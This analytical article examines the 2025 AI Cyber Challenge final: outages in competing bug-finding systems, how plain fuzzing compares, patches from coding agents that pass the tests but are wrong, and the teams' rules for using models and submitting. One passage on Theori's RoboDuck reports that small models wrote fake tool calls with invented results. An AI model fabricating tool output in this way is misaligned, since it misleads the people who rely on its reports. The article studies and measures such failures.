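Team Atlanta had tried to keep faults from spreading. The team's *Atlantis Infrastructure* explains that each challenge had its own manager on a separate machine, with its own share of the budget, so that a crash on one challenge wouldn't affect the others. Atlantis also contained three bug-finding systems that shared as little as possible: one for C, one for Java, and Atlantis-Multilang, which handled both. Atlantis-Multilang used the more cautious methods and found 73 percent of the PoVs that Atlantis submitted.

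This design probably explains why the failure affected only POI. But both Atlantis-Java and Atlantis-Multilang should have been searching the library, and neither produced anything, so the fault was probably in something they shared, such as the challenge manager or the step that builds the project. The failure did not change the ranking, because Atlantis won by 173 points.

Shellphish, the team behind Artiphishell, reported several faults in its system, including a misconfigured language-model budget. Artiphishell spent only $2,900 of the $50,000 available, which is surprisingly little because lkmidas describes its most important component, GrammarGuy, as a heavy user of language models. GrammarGuy was meant to work through a project's entire codebase and write descriptions of valid inputs for the fuzzers. The low spending suggests that the wrong setting severely limited GrammarGuy, although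 the team may have planned to spend less than the maximum.

The most damaging fault in a system that kept running was probably BugBuster's. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *ATLANTIS* that it found 41 vulnerabilities, second only to Atlantis's 43. But a bug in how it submitted its results lost it most of its patch points. Only four of its patches counted, three of them correct, and they earned 14.2 points, compared with 171.0 for Atlantis.

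BugBuster would have needed about 16 more correct patches, each bundled with its PoV, to overtake Buttercup, assuming they scored the same on average as the patches and bundles that did get through. It had PoVs for more than enough flaws. Without the submission bug, the team might have won second place and $3 million, provided that its unsubmitted patches were good enough.

The bug may have been in two components that the team added at the last minute to control which patches BugBuster submitted. BugBuster often found the same flaw several times and wrote a patch each time, and under the final rules surplus patches lowered a team's accuracy. One new component tested each patch against the PoVs for other suspected flaws, to find patches that fixed the same flaw, and the other selected which patches to submit. According to lkmidas, the team finished them very close to the deadline, which he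 calls "a nightmare for testing". He doesn't connect them with the lost points, but he was writing before anyone outside knew the results.

### A bug that Team Atlanta caught in time

Atlantis came close to a similar failure. The rules barred patches from changing a project's fuzzing harnesses, so the patching component was set not to edit any file with "fuzz" in its path. This had worked in all the team's own tests. A few hours before the deadline, the team ran a last test with the organisers' server and found that Atlantis wasn't producing any patches.

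The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the project directories, as in "r3-ossfuzz-sqlite3". Every file's path therefore contained "fuzz", so Atlantis treated every file as a harness. One team member at first blamed the randomness of language models, but a colleague then noticed "Permission denied" in the logs. The team called its patching specialists and had a fix within an hour.

If the bug had blocked every patch in the final, Atlantis would have lost its 171.0 patch points and nearly all of its 136.2 bundle points, leaving it in sixth place with about 86 points. But the bug might have done no harm. In a separate account of the final, Team Atlanta says that none of the challenges had the prefix that triggered it.

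The bug had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. Anyone who knew both the rule and the directory names could have predicted its effect, but the team had written the rule without knowing the names. The failure was also easy to explain once someone read the log. The initial suspicion of the language models matters because when a system behaves a little differently on every run, its builders can easily blame that variation for an ordinary bug.

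### Small differences that hid flaws

Many other losses came from small differences between what a system expected and what the organisers had set up. Zhang and colleagues examined planted flaws that a standard fuzzer could find but some or all of the systems missed. Most of these misses were unrelated to how well the systems could search for flaws.

Several teams had installed their own versions of the standard fuzzers. But the challenges based on PDFBox bypassed the teams' versions of Jazzer, the usual fuzzer for Java, by downloading their own copy. A challenge based on the image library libavif used a testing framework called FuzzTest, which starts a fuzzer in its own way, and systems built for the usual method couldn't start properly on it.

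A system could also run the right input and fail to detect the flaw. In the video decoder dav1d, the planted flaw was an integer overflow. The sanitizer most people use for C programs detects misused memory but not integer overflows. A different sanitizer does detect them, and only Buttercup handled the challenge correctly. Some systems similarly missed the systemd flaw that needed a second run.

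Lacrosse's method grouped crashes too finely, while systems that grouped them by function merged the five nearly identical flaws in shadowsocks-libev. BugBuster's team had tried two ways to merge more duplicates, by comparing the sequences of function calls leading to a crash and by asking a language model. Both sometimes merged different flaws, so the team kept a simpler method that merged less.

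Large builds also used up time. Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to patch each flaw so that it could handle dozens of challenges. For one flaw in Wireshark, the build took most of that time and left too little to write and test a patch. One of Atlantis's patching agents later repaired this flaw in the laboratory. Altogether, there were nine flaws that simple agents could patch in the laboratory but that no system patched in the final.

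### What ordinary fuzzing would have found

Zhang and colleagues ran many copies of standard fuzzers in parallel on the same challenges, without language models, to see how much the elaborate systems added. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

The fuzzing result compares well with the official results. Kim and colleagues list 43 vulnerabilities for Atlantis, 41 for BugBuster, 34 for RoboDuck, 28 each for Buttercup, FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell, and one for Lacrosse. These numbers match the teams' counts of accurate PoVs, so they probably include some unplanted flaws, which the fuzzing result leaves out. Plain fuzzing may have found more planted flaws than five of the seven systems did.

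Zhang and colleagues judge that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. It would have had to patch flaws as well as find them, because submitting all 34 PoVs immediately would have earned only 68 points, and third place required 210.7. A correct patch and its bundle add 10 points if the system submits everything immediately, and 7.5 if it does so halfway through the challenge. The system would have needed 15 to 22 correct patches, depending on its speed.

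Reaching third place this way seems achievable, but not easy. In the laboratory, two patching agents, Claude Code and one of Atlantis's own, could together repair 36 of the 63 flaws. If they could repair the same share of the 34 flaws that fuzzing found, they would fix about 19. A fast system could have reached third place with that many, but a slow one might not have, and wrong patches would have lowered the system's accuracy. The third-place score was also unusually low because RoboDuck had largely stopped scoring after phase 4.

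The laboratory conditions were more favourable than the final in some ways. Zhang and colleagues ran each technique three times and counted a flaw if any run succeeded, while a system in the final had one chance. They also had to estimate how much computing power a system could have spared for each challenge. A person in a laboratory can notice a failed build and start again, but nobody could do that during the final. On the other hand, the researchers might have found more flaws with more time, a different fuzzer or some of the teams' private collections of starting inputs. They didn't test each team's techniques separately on one platform, so the comparison can't show how much any single technique contributed.

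In the final, BugBuster found almost as many flaws as Atlantis while spending only $1,100 on language models. Its team had chosen simple, stable methods, and it searched for flaws mainly with conventional fuzzing and program analysis. Language models only helped with tasks such as writing starting inputs. BugBuster's fuzzers were more sophisticated than those in the laboratory test, but its result suggests that the 34 flaws were not just a product of ideal conditions.

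The more elaborate methods found flaws that fuzzing alone could not. The systems produced PoVs for 22 planted flaws that the laboratory fuzzers missed. Fifteen were in challenges that gave the systems a recent code change, which indicated roughly where to look. Others required an input in a complicated format, or one that passed through compression or text encoding before it reached the flaw. FuzzingBrain found several of them although its fuzzing was basic, which suggests that its language models were responsible.

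Even a perfectly reliable system using these techniques would have missed some flaws. One PDFBox harness contained four flaws that made the program run too long and two that exhausted its memory. Once a fuzzer had found one of the four, it kept triggering that flaw and couldn't reach two of the others. To reach them, a system would have had to repair the first flaw during the search, and no system tried this.

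### What the rehearsals caught and missed

The organisers held three unscored rounds before the final so that the teams could find problems like these. Kim and colleagues give the details:

| Round | Start (2025) | Challenges | Most at once | Time per challenge | Budget: cloud + models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rehearsal | 1 April | 2 | 2 | 48 hours | $20,000 + $10,000 |
| Second rehearsal | 6 May | 15 | 4 | 8 or 24 hours | $20,000 + $10,000 |
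| Third rehearsal | 5 June | 30 | 8 | 6 or 12 hours | $50,000 + $30,000 |
| Final | 26 June | 55 | 8 | 6 or 12 hours | $85,000 + $50,000 |

(Zhang and colleagues count 53 challenges in the final. Where the table gives two times, the shorter one is for examining a change to the code and the longer one for searching a whole project.)

The rehearsals exposed many problems. In the first rehearsal, BugBuster's main fuzzers stopped halfway because they had collected so many inputs that compressing and unpacking them took too long. The team added a component to discard inputs that reached no new code. In the second, that component was too slow for the larger number of challenges, so the team replaced its algorithm. That rehearsal also overloaded the software that passed messages between BugBuster's components, and the system began to reach the limits on how often it could call the language models.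 Team Atlanta also encountered exhausted quotas, unexplained delays and outages at the model providers during the rehearsals, and added ways to handle them.

Each increase in size had revealed new faults, and the final was nearly twice as large as the last rehearsal. It also used different challenges, from 30 projects instead of 14, so some problems could appear for the first time. A slow build-up of unfinished jobs, like RoboDuck's, is especially easy to miss in a shorter test.

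The systems also kept changing after each rehearsal. The final rules on duplicates and accuracy came out around the time of the third rehearsal, three weeks before the final, so BugBuster's new patch components never ran in an official rehearsal. According to lkmidas, even small changes by the organisers, such as a new way of building the projects, could take a day or two to handle.

The teams' own testing had gaps too. BugBuster's team had collected about 80 known bugs from 40 projects and tested the system continually. But the team usually restarted the tests whenever someone added a feature, so the system rarely ran for long without interruption. Many faults produced no error message. A component with a wrong setting might just find less, and lkmidas, who hadn't written most of the components, often couldn't tell whether a result was poor or normal. Team Atlanta held four internal rounds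 in addition to the three official ones, and none of the seven revealed the bug in its rule about file names.

Better engineering would have helped, but it was no guarantee. In a talk published by o2lab, FuzzingBrain's team says that running many strategies at once caused crashes and race conditions, which are errors that depend on which of two operations finishes first. According to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, Trail of Bits had rebuilt Buttercup almost from scratch, partly to make it more reliable. The company tested the whole system after every change and reviewed all new code before adding it. lkmidas envied this discipline and thought it much better than his own team's. Buttercup still largely stopped scoring after phase 3.

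If Wireshark's build was the cause, nobody had all the information needed to foresee it. The organisers knew how large the build was, but not how many copies each system would make or when it would delete them. The teams, who knew how their systems stored files, didn't know which projects they would receive. Even without predicting Wireshark, a system that checked its free disk space before each build and deleted the files of finished challenges would have coped with any large project. The teams could have tested this by running the system on a disk that was too small.

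## Patches that passed the tests and were still wrong in 2025

Even a system that ran without a fault could not reliably determine whether its patches were right. It could check that a patch stopped the crash and that the project's tests still passed. Researchers gave the planted flaws from the final to two simpler repair agents and reviewed the resulting patches by hand. More than a third of the patches that passed both checks were wrong.

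### What the repair loop can check

A system has to work out what caused the crash before it can repair the login program. A language model starts from the sanitizer's report, which shows which line wrote past the end of the 64-byte space and lists the function calls that led there. It then searches the code for where the length comes from. Atlantis, Buttercup, RoboDuck and Artiphishell had a separate step for finding the cause. The repair loop then runs until the model has written a patch that builds, stops the PoV and (except in BugBuster) passes the project's own tests.

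These checks cover very few inputs. The PoV is a single message, and the programmers wrote their tests before they knew about the flaw. A patch that cuts every name to 32 letters will pass if all the users in the tests have short names. The checks can't detect any errors left in the finished patch.

The loop removes many bad patches. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026), an analysis of security patches written by language models, found that only 24.8 percent were fully correct. Another 10.3 percent kept the program working but left the flaw in place, which the paper describes as the most dangerous result. Replaying the PoV would catch all of those. The project's tests can catch other mistakes. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote 12 patches that stopped the attack but failed the functional tests.

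### How many flaws the systems patched

The seven systems together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal, the systems had patched 15 of 59 flaws, taking an average of two hours per patch.

Carney gives these results out of 70 known flaws, while Zhang and colleagues count 63 and leave out the five unscored challenges. Carney's total also covers 28 projects instead of 24. Four of the five unscored challenges used projects that appeared nowhere else in the final, so the seven extra flaws were probably in those five challenges. On either count, 43 flaws were patched, which is 61 percent of 70 or 68 percent of 63.

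"Patched" here means that the contest accepted a patch. The organisers tested patches against every team's PoVs, so their check was stricter than any that a system could run itself. A patch could still pass this check while changing the program in a way that no test covered.

### Accuracy by team

The teams differed widely in how many of their submitted patches were accurate. The table also shows each system's patch points before the accuracy multiplier and what the system checked before submitting a patch. It leaves out Lacrosse, which earned only 5.4 patch points.

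| System | Accurate patches | Patch points | PoVs replayed before submission | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | 100% | 54.3 | up to 20 per flaw | 5 minutes of fuzzing, model as judge |
| Atlantis | 83.8% | 171.1 | all it had | model as judge |
| Buttercup | 79.2% | 101.2 | up to 15 | – |
| BugBuster | 75% (3 of 4) | 14.2 | all it had | – |
| RoboDuck | 31.7% | 110.3 | all it had | – |
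| FuzzingBrain | 23.3% | 77.6 | up to 5 | 25 seconds of fuzzing and a model as judge, only for patches without a PoV |

Accuracy is a poor measure of how many flaws a system could repair. RoboDuck earned more patch points than Buttercup, and FuzzingBrain earned more than Artiphishell. No patch was worth more than 6 points, so RoboDuck probably had at least 19 accurate patches, along with 40 or more inaccurate ones.

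Zhang and colleagues trace the low accuracy figures for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain to bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. They think this probably happened because the systems wrote many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. Surplus patches lowered a team's accuracy, so a low figure may reflect a failure to remove duplicates as much as faulty repairs.

They attribute Artiphishell's perfect record partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges the system happened to patch, and don't conclude that it had solved the problem of wrong patches. The record also rests on a small sample. At 3 to 6 points per patch, 54.3 points correspond to between 10 and 18 patches. A system whose patches are right 80 percent of the time would get ten in a row right about once in nine tries.

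A bad patch could lose a team points twice, because it also made any bundle that contained it wrong. Of the 99 bundles the teams submitted, eight were wrong, and in seven of those the links were right but the patch had failed. FuzzingBrain submitted five of the eight wrong bundles, and its bundles for Java projects scored a total of −1.1 points.

### Two simpler agents in the laboratory

The contest records can't show how often a patch that passes the tests is wrong, because the scoring relied on tests too. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two repair agents on the 63 planted flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The other was MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis. The agents received a PoV and a crash report for each flaw, so they didn't have to find the flaws themselves. Two of the researchers, Younggi Park and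 Fabian Fleischer, then checked the patches by hand.

| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the test | 63 | 63 |
| Flaws with a patch that passed every automatic check | 53 | 57 |
| Of these, wrong on manual review | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Flaws repaired correctly | 33 | 31 |

Claude Code correctly repaired 52 percent of the flaws, and MultiRetrieval 49 percent. The automatic checks alone would have put those figures at 84 and 90 percent, with MultiRetrieval ahead.

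For most of the flaws that the agents repaired, the crash report pointed to the faulty code and the repair was well known. These repairs included adding a missing length check, correcting a format string, and deleting a backdoor that the organisers had labelled "flag".

The contest systems patched 43 flaws, including 27 of the 36 that at least one of the simple agents could repair and 16 that neither could. Zhang and colleagues cite several of these 16 where a contest system found the proper repair and the simple agents had produced an incomplete or harmful one. The contest systems had an advantage, though, because seven of them were working on the same flaws and some ran several agents each.

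Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the contest systems mostly had lower rates of wrong patches than the two agents. This is plausible for Atlantis and Buttercup, but the comparison is loose. Reviewers read the laboratory patches and could reject any that changed what the program did. In the contest figures, surplus patches count as failures, and some patches with hidden errors probably count as successes.

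### What was wrong with the patches

A programmer who reads one of these patches can usually explain the mistake easily, while many of the outages in the same final are harder to explain.

**A limit in place of a repair.** Several flaws in the Java libraries PDFBox and POI made the program run forever. The agents often stopped this by limiting how many times a loop could run. As a simplified example (not the code of either library), suppose a file contains a chain of records, each of which gives the position of the next:

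```
position = first_record
while position != 0:
    record = read(position)
    process(record)
    position = record.next
```

An attacker can make the third record point back to the first, and the program never finishes. A patch that treats only the symptom adds a counter:

```
count = 0
position = first_record
while position != 0 and count < 10000:
    record = read(position)
    process(record)
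    position = record.next
    count = count + 1
```

The PoV no longer hangs, and the project's tests pass if none of them uses a very long file. But the program still processes the attacker's three records thousands of times, and a genuine file with 12,000 records loses its last 2,000 without any warning. A proper repair recognises the circle:

```
visited = empty set
position = first_record
while position != 0:
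    if position in visited: reject the file
    add position to visited
    record = read(position)
    process(record)
    position = record.next
```

Infinite loops are hard for an agent to patch because a program that times out doesn't produce a crash report pointing to the faulty line. Zhang and colleagues list seven Java flaws for which neither the agents nor the contest systems produced a valid patch, and four of them were infinite loops.

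One patch to PDFBox made the PoV fail but left the program's XML reader insecure. PDF files can contain forms written in XML, a text format in which a document can point to other files or web addresses for the program reading it to fetch. An attacker can use this to make a server read its own private files or contact machines on its internal network. Preventing this in PDFBox requires changing several settings of the XML reader. The patch changed some of them but left out a critical one.

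In the web-server library Mongoose, the crash reports were misleading. The project combines its source files into one large file, with markers that make crash reports name the original files. Agents repaired the files named in the reports and missed the combined one.

People also write incomplete fixes. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites a repair to PyYAML, a Python library for reading configuration files, that still let attackers run their own code. It gives similar examples from the image library Pillow and the web framework Django.

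A planted flaw in the image library libavif made the program read past the end of a block of memory while converting an image to red, green and blue values. The conversion uses the colours of neighbouring pixels. One patch prevented the bad read but mishandled the neighbours, so the colours at the edges came out wrong. The patched program did not crash, and no test compared those pixels with the correct ones.

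A patch for Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files, caused a similar problem. The flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the folder it was unpacked into. The fix only had to check where each link in the archive pointed, but the patch also rewrote relative links ("the file next to this one") as absolute ones, which break when someone moves the folder.

One patch for the network proxy shadowsocks-libev introduced a new bug by adding an extra `break`, the C instruction that leaves a loop or a block of alternatives early. Part of the code that handles text encoding came after the `break` and could no longer run. The patched function is very large, so such a side effect is easy to miss.

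Patches for the systemd flaw that caused a crash only on the second run went wrong in several ways. The program released the same block of memory twice. One patch removed one of the two releases, which stopped the crash but leaked memory, because in some cases the program now never released the block. Another patch cleared the outdated pointer only where the crash had occurred, although the fault was in a shared function that other parts of the program also used.

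**Missing knowledge of the project.** Wireshark keeps both the length stated in a packet and a length it has verified. An attacker controls the stated length, just as in the login program. Several patches added a length check but used the stated length. The check looks right to anyone who doesn't know which Wireshark function returns which length.

### Newer models make fewer of these mistakes

In February 2026, many of the same researchers repeated the test with newer models. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) covers ten combinations of four coding agents and five models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each combination had up to three attempts at each of the 63 flaws and received the error messages after a failed attempt. Seven people checked the 630 resulting patches by hand.

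The best combination repaired about 45 flaws correctly, and about 20 percent of its patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. In the earlier test, Claude Code repaired 33 correctly, and 38 percent of its passing patches were wrong. The weakest combination repaired about 36 correctly, and about 40 percent of its passing patches were wrong.

These rounded figures imply that about 56 of the best combination's patches passed the automatic checks, compared with about 60 of the weakest combination's. The checks barely separated the two, and may even have ranked the weakest above the best. Pass counts would also miss most of the progress since 2025, when Claude Code already had 53 passing patches.

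Each combination of model and agent ran only once, so differences of a few patches may be due to chance. The model mattered more than the agent, and Opus 4.6 did clearly better than Opus 4.5.

The reviewers sorted the 145 wrong patches by type. Some patches belong to more than one type, so the counts for each type add up to more than 145.

| Type of mistake | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what the program does | 55 | A correct check, followed by an early exit that skips later work |
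| Treats the symptom | 38 | Making a memory block larger when the size calculation is wrong |
| Check too weak or incomplete | 28 | A limit on memory requests that still allows huge ones |
| Wrong function or data type | 15 | Trusting the length that a packet claims |
| Wrong kind of protection | 15 | Restricting a dangerous feature in the logging library Log4j that should be off entirely |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | – |

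The most common mistake was changing what the program does, which is also the hardest mistake for the contest's tests to catch. Testing a patch against more PoVs can reveal that a check it added is too weak, but not that the patch skips work the program should still do.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found the same pattern on a different set of flaws. (Xing was on the team behind BugBuster.) They collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects. For each bug, the developers had added or changed tests as part of the fix, often to check inputs close to the one that caused the crash. The researchers hid these tests from the agents and used them to judge the patches.

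| Model | Patch stops the crash | Passes the old tests | Passes the developers' new tests | Stops the crash but fails the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% of those that stop it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% of those that stop it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% of those that stop it |

Nearly every patch, correct or not, passed the projects' existing tests, so BugBuster may not have lost much by skipping them.

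One bug in this set was in the programming language PHP. Its `range` function, which makes a list of numbers between two values, crashed if one value was 9.9 and the other was an empty list. A patch that rejects any input mixing numbers with other types stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests. But PHP is designed to accept a number together with a piece of text such as `'0'`, which it converts to a number. The patch fails the developers' new test, which checks this case.

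The developers' tests are demanding, and a patch that solves the problem in another reasonable way may fail them, so some of the 32.7 percent may be acceptable. On the other hand, the fixes for these old bugs had long been public, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Models newer than Opus 4.7 may do better on both sets of flaws, but a high rate of stopped crashes wouldn't be enough to show that they do.

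### Checks that might catch a wrong patch

Giving an agent more information about a crash helps only modestly with fixing the cause. Le and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 the code that triggered each of 62 bugs in the programming language Go. The number of patches that stopped the crash rose from 43 to 59, but the number that also passed the developers' tests rose only from 26 to 30, so most of the additional patches stopped the crash without fixing the underlying bug.

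Testing a patch against many PoVs catches incomplete fixes, provided that the PoVs reach the flaw in different ways. For example, a patch that rejects only the length 200 fails when the system tries 180. Most of the contest systems wrote patches using a few PoVs to save time, or replayed a larger set before submitting. But twenty messages that differ only in the stated length don't test a second path to the same flaw, which perhaps only a rival has found.

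Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems checked their patches with several PoVs, fuzzing after the patch, or a model that criticised the patch. The record doesn't show how much any of these checks helped. RoboDuck replayed all its PoVs and was still among the least accurate, but its surplus patches could have hidden any benefit.

Fuzzing a patched program can reveal other inputs that still trigger the flaw. Artiphishell did this for five minutes per patch, and Zhang and colleagues partly credit it for the system's perfect record. But standard fuzzers missed nearly half of the planted flaws in the laboratory, even with far more time. If a flaw needs a complicated input to trigger it, finding nothing in five minutes is weak evidence that the patch fixed it.

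An ordinary fuzzer also looks for crashes, and a program that produces an image with the wrong colours doesn't necessarily crash. To find such changes, a system could run harmless inputs through the original and patched programs and compare the results, much as Mayhem's generated tests did in 2016. For example, unpacking the same ordinary archive with both versions of Commons Compress would have revealed the rewritten links. But some repairs are supposed to change the output, so the system would have to determine which differences matter.

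Atlantis and Artiphishell both used a language model to judge patches. In Atlantis, the model checked whether a patch fixed the cause of the bug and followed the planned repair. In Artiphishell, it checked whether a patch was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. A model can detect a suspicious early exit without an input that exposes it, but it may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the patch.

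Team Atlanta also tested a variant in which the judge compares several patches for the same flaw. They collected patches from three to ten agents, all of which had passed every automatic check, and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the best one without telling it which were correct. For flaws with at least one wrong patch, its choices did better than any single agent at almost every group size and matched the best agent at the rest. A tie is still useful because nobody knows beforehand which agent will do best. Three agents were usually enough, and adding more increased the cost without reliably improving the result.

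Team Atlanta explains that a clean repair stands out next to one that adds needless checks or changes unrelated code. Comparing patches this way only works if at least one of them is correct. In the Wireshark challenge, many agents wrote patches that trusted the packet's claimed length. If every candidate patch does this, the judge has no correct one to choose, and someone who knows Wireshark has to notice the mistake.

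## Choices left to language models in the AI Cyber Challenge

In the 2025 systems, language models mainly judged where a flaw might be, which input would trigger it and how to repair it. The builders decided beforehand most of what a system would do with a model's output, such as a verdict on a patch, and wrote those decisions into ordinary code. That code mainly controlled how much to spend, when to stop and when to submit.

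### Buttercup, RoboDuck and Atlantis

Trail of Bits built Buttercup as a fixed workflow. Its engineers divided each challenge into small tasks and used language models only for those that older tools did badly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team believed mid-priced models were good enough for tasks this small. Trail of Bits says it used no reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer. To patch a vulnerability, Buttercup used separate agents to find the cause, plan the repair, write it, and, if it failed, work out why.

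Buttercup's workflow fixed the order of the steps but left a good deal open within them, including the important choice of what to target. Most of the systems with an agent for writing PoVs first listed suspected flaws for it to work on. Buttercup had no such step, so its agent chose its own targets. The fixed workflow didn't keep model use low either, since Buttercup spent $21,100 on models while RoboDuck spent only $11,500.

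RoboDuck takes what Theori (2025) calls an "LLM-first" approach, in which models handle every part of the task and older tools serve as a backup. For this reason, Trail of Bits groups RoboDuck with FuzzingBrain, separately from the other systems. Theori claims that no other team had models write PoVs directly, but Zhang and colleagues found agents for this in five of the seven systems.

RoboDuck began by collecting reports of possible flaws. Two models read the code one function at a time and also in chunks of several files. Infer, a conventional tool that analyses code without running it, added more reports, about 99.9 percent of them false. Another model call then rated each report as "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. RoboDuck used the probability the model gave each word, and took several samples because the answers varied.

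The model ranked the reports, but Theori had fixed the share that would go further. Only the top 20 percent went to an agent for closer examination, within a spending limit for each challenge. Rating a report cost about $0.001 and examining it about $0.50. For 10,000 reports, the ratings would cost $10 and examining the top 20 percent would cost $1,000. Examining every report would cost $5,000, a tenth of the model budget for the whole final. A real flaw ranked below the cutoff would go no further unless the fuzzers found it.

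RoboDuck sent the surviving reports to its PoV and patching agents at the same time. Three models tried to write each PoV in parallel, and as soon as one model's PoV caused a crash, the code stopped the other two models.

Team Atlanta relied on a variety of methods in its system, Atlantis, and included any that found something the others missed. The team built six of Atlantis's eight patching agents, and the other two were the general coding agents Aider and SWE-agent. Atlantis stopped work on a flaw once any agent produced a valid patch, so the patch it used could depend on which agent succeeded first.

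| Decision | Buttercup | RoboDuck | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look | fuzzers, and an agent that chooses its own targets | models rank suspected flaws, code keeps the top 20% | fuzzers, and an agent that chooses among suspected flaws |
| When to start a patch | code: once there is a PoV | code: once a report passes the filter | code: once there is a PoV |
| Whether a patch is good enough | code: tests | code: tests | code: tests, and a model as judge |
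| When to submit a patch | code: at once, after removing duplicates | code: after at least 45 minutes if there is no PoV | code: at once, after removing duplicates |

When a challenge consisted of a change to the code, most systems concentrated on the changed files. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on Atlantis's patching agents, notes that this approach can miss flaws, because a change can switch on a feature and so expose an old flaw elsewhere. RoboDuck had two agents read each change, one in full and the other without the code the compiler didn't use.

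The Java challenges give the best evidence on whether leaving more to models helped, because 22 of their 23 planted flaws came in the first two phases, when most systems were still working. The two systems that relied most on models, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, earned the most points for Java PoVs, with 31.6 and 29.7 after the accuracy penalty. Atlantis earned 27.0 and Buttercup 21.3. Atlantis may have trailed only because it failed on POI, which had seven of the 23 flaws, but Buttercup had no known outage that early to explain its lower score.

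### How Theori restricted its agents

RoboDuck's agents had less freedom than the label "LLM-first" suggests. Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) compares an agent's task to a maze in which most paths are dead ends, and the team tried to close off as many of them as possible. Giving each agent a command line would have been the simplest design, but searching the Linux source code for the word "main" would return 9 megabytes of text, far more than the model could take in.

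Theori instead gave a few narrow tools to the agent that answered questions about the code. One showed the definition of a named function, another listed the places that referred to it, and a third showed about 50 lines of a file. If a search produced too many results, the agent got an error message with an instruction to be more specific. The PoV agent couldn't read the source code itself, so it had to question the first agent about it. It used another agent to run the debugger. Theori accepts that dividing up the work can rule out valid shortcuts, but considers the added reliability worth it.

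The models still did things that Theori hadn't planned. OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes kept working when it seemed to have enough information to finish, so the team added code that told it to stop once the conversation reached a certain length. Some small models wrote out fake tool calls with invented results, which almost guaranteed failure, so Theori forced a real tool call at every step. These were malfunctions rather than strategies, and once the team had seen them in testing, it could predict that they would happen again, but not when.

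### Rules for submitting

RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse could submit a patch for a flaw they had never triggered. This makes sense for a flaw that is easy to see in the code but hard to reach with an input. The risk is that the system can't test whether the patch works. All three teams therefore limited the number of these patches and made the system hold them back for a time, during which a PoV might turn up. The scoring formula gives the most that such a patch could earn, out of 6 points:

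| System | Earliest submission without a PoV | In a 6-hour challenge | In a 12-hour challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | after 45 minutes, if its patches with PoVs had done well enough | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| FuzzingBrain | halfway through | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Lacrosse | 30 minutes before the deadline | 3.3 | 3.1 |

RoboDuck's wait reduced the patch's value by less than half a point, but it also left less time for a PoV to appear. Lacrosse gave up nearly half the value. Both choices were scripted, so anyone with the code could have predicted the earliest minute a patch would go out, but not which flaw it would fix.

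The organisers sent the teams 13 reports to assess. Atlantis and Buttercup called a report correct only if it matched one of their own PoVs, and otherwise submitted nothing. FuzzingBrain did the same, except that it asked a model about unmatched reports and submitted an answer if the model classified the report as correct. So none of the three could label a report false, although five of the 13 were false. Buttercup assessed only one report. Atlantis assessed eight and got two wrong because it had matched PoVs to false reports.

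BugBuster relied mainly on a model's opinion and got ten of the 13 right, the most of any system, while Artiphishell got nine. Guessing was the better policy under the scoring rules. If a system had nine accurate submissions on a challenge, one wrong assessment lowered its score there by 0.01 percent, while a right one could add as much as one point. RoboDuck guessed by first marking a report as false if it matched none of the flaws the system suspected, and could change the answer later.

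Four systems also calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all the crashes they had found. If one patch stops crashes A and B and another stops only B, the system needs to submit only the first. Atlantis and Buttercup repeated this calculation whenever a new PoV arrived. BugBuster did it every hour, and Artiphishell waited at least an hour before submitting, in case it found a smaller set. RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse had no such step.

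### How RoboDuck lost second place

Before the accuracy penalty, RoboDuck led Buttercup 227.0 points to 220.0. The penalty reduced RoboDuck's score by 16.3 points to 210.7 and Buttercup's to 219.4, leaving RoboDuck 8.7 points behind.

The counts below come from the totals and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues. They leave out duplicate PoVs.

| | PoVs counted | Accurate | Patches counted | Accurate |
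|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | 55 | 34 | 63 | 20 |
| Buttercup | 31 | 28 | 24 | 19 |

RoboDuck submitted 39 more patches than Buttercup but had only one more accurate patch. It also had 21 inaccurate PoVs, compared with Buttercup's three. RoboDuck's penalty was 7.2 percent of its score. FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse lost larger shares, 8.1 and 10.7 percent, but their scores were lower.

Zhang and colleagues blame Theori's aggressive strategy, but submitting doubtful patches wasn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose a system has earned 20 points on a challenge, with eight accurate submissions and 12 inaccurate ones. The multiplier takes away 2.6 of those points. One more wrong patch would take away another 0.35, while a correct one submitted halfway through would earn 4.5. So even a patch with a one-in-ten chance of being right would be worth submitting, as long as the system didn't put it in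 a bundle.

A surplus patch for a flaw that the system has already repaired can't earn any points. Surplus patches probably caused much of RoboDuck's problem, since its bad submissions came in bursts on one or two challenges. The three systems that didn't calculate a smallest set of patches had patch accuracies between 23 and 33 percent, while the other four had between 75 and 100 percent. However, those three systems were also the only ones that submitted patches without a PoV, so these figures can't separate the two causes. If surplus patches were the main cause, RoboDuck lost second place because it lacked some fairly ordinary code to filter them out.

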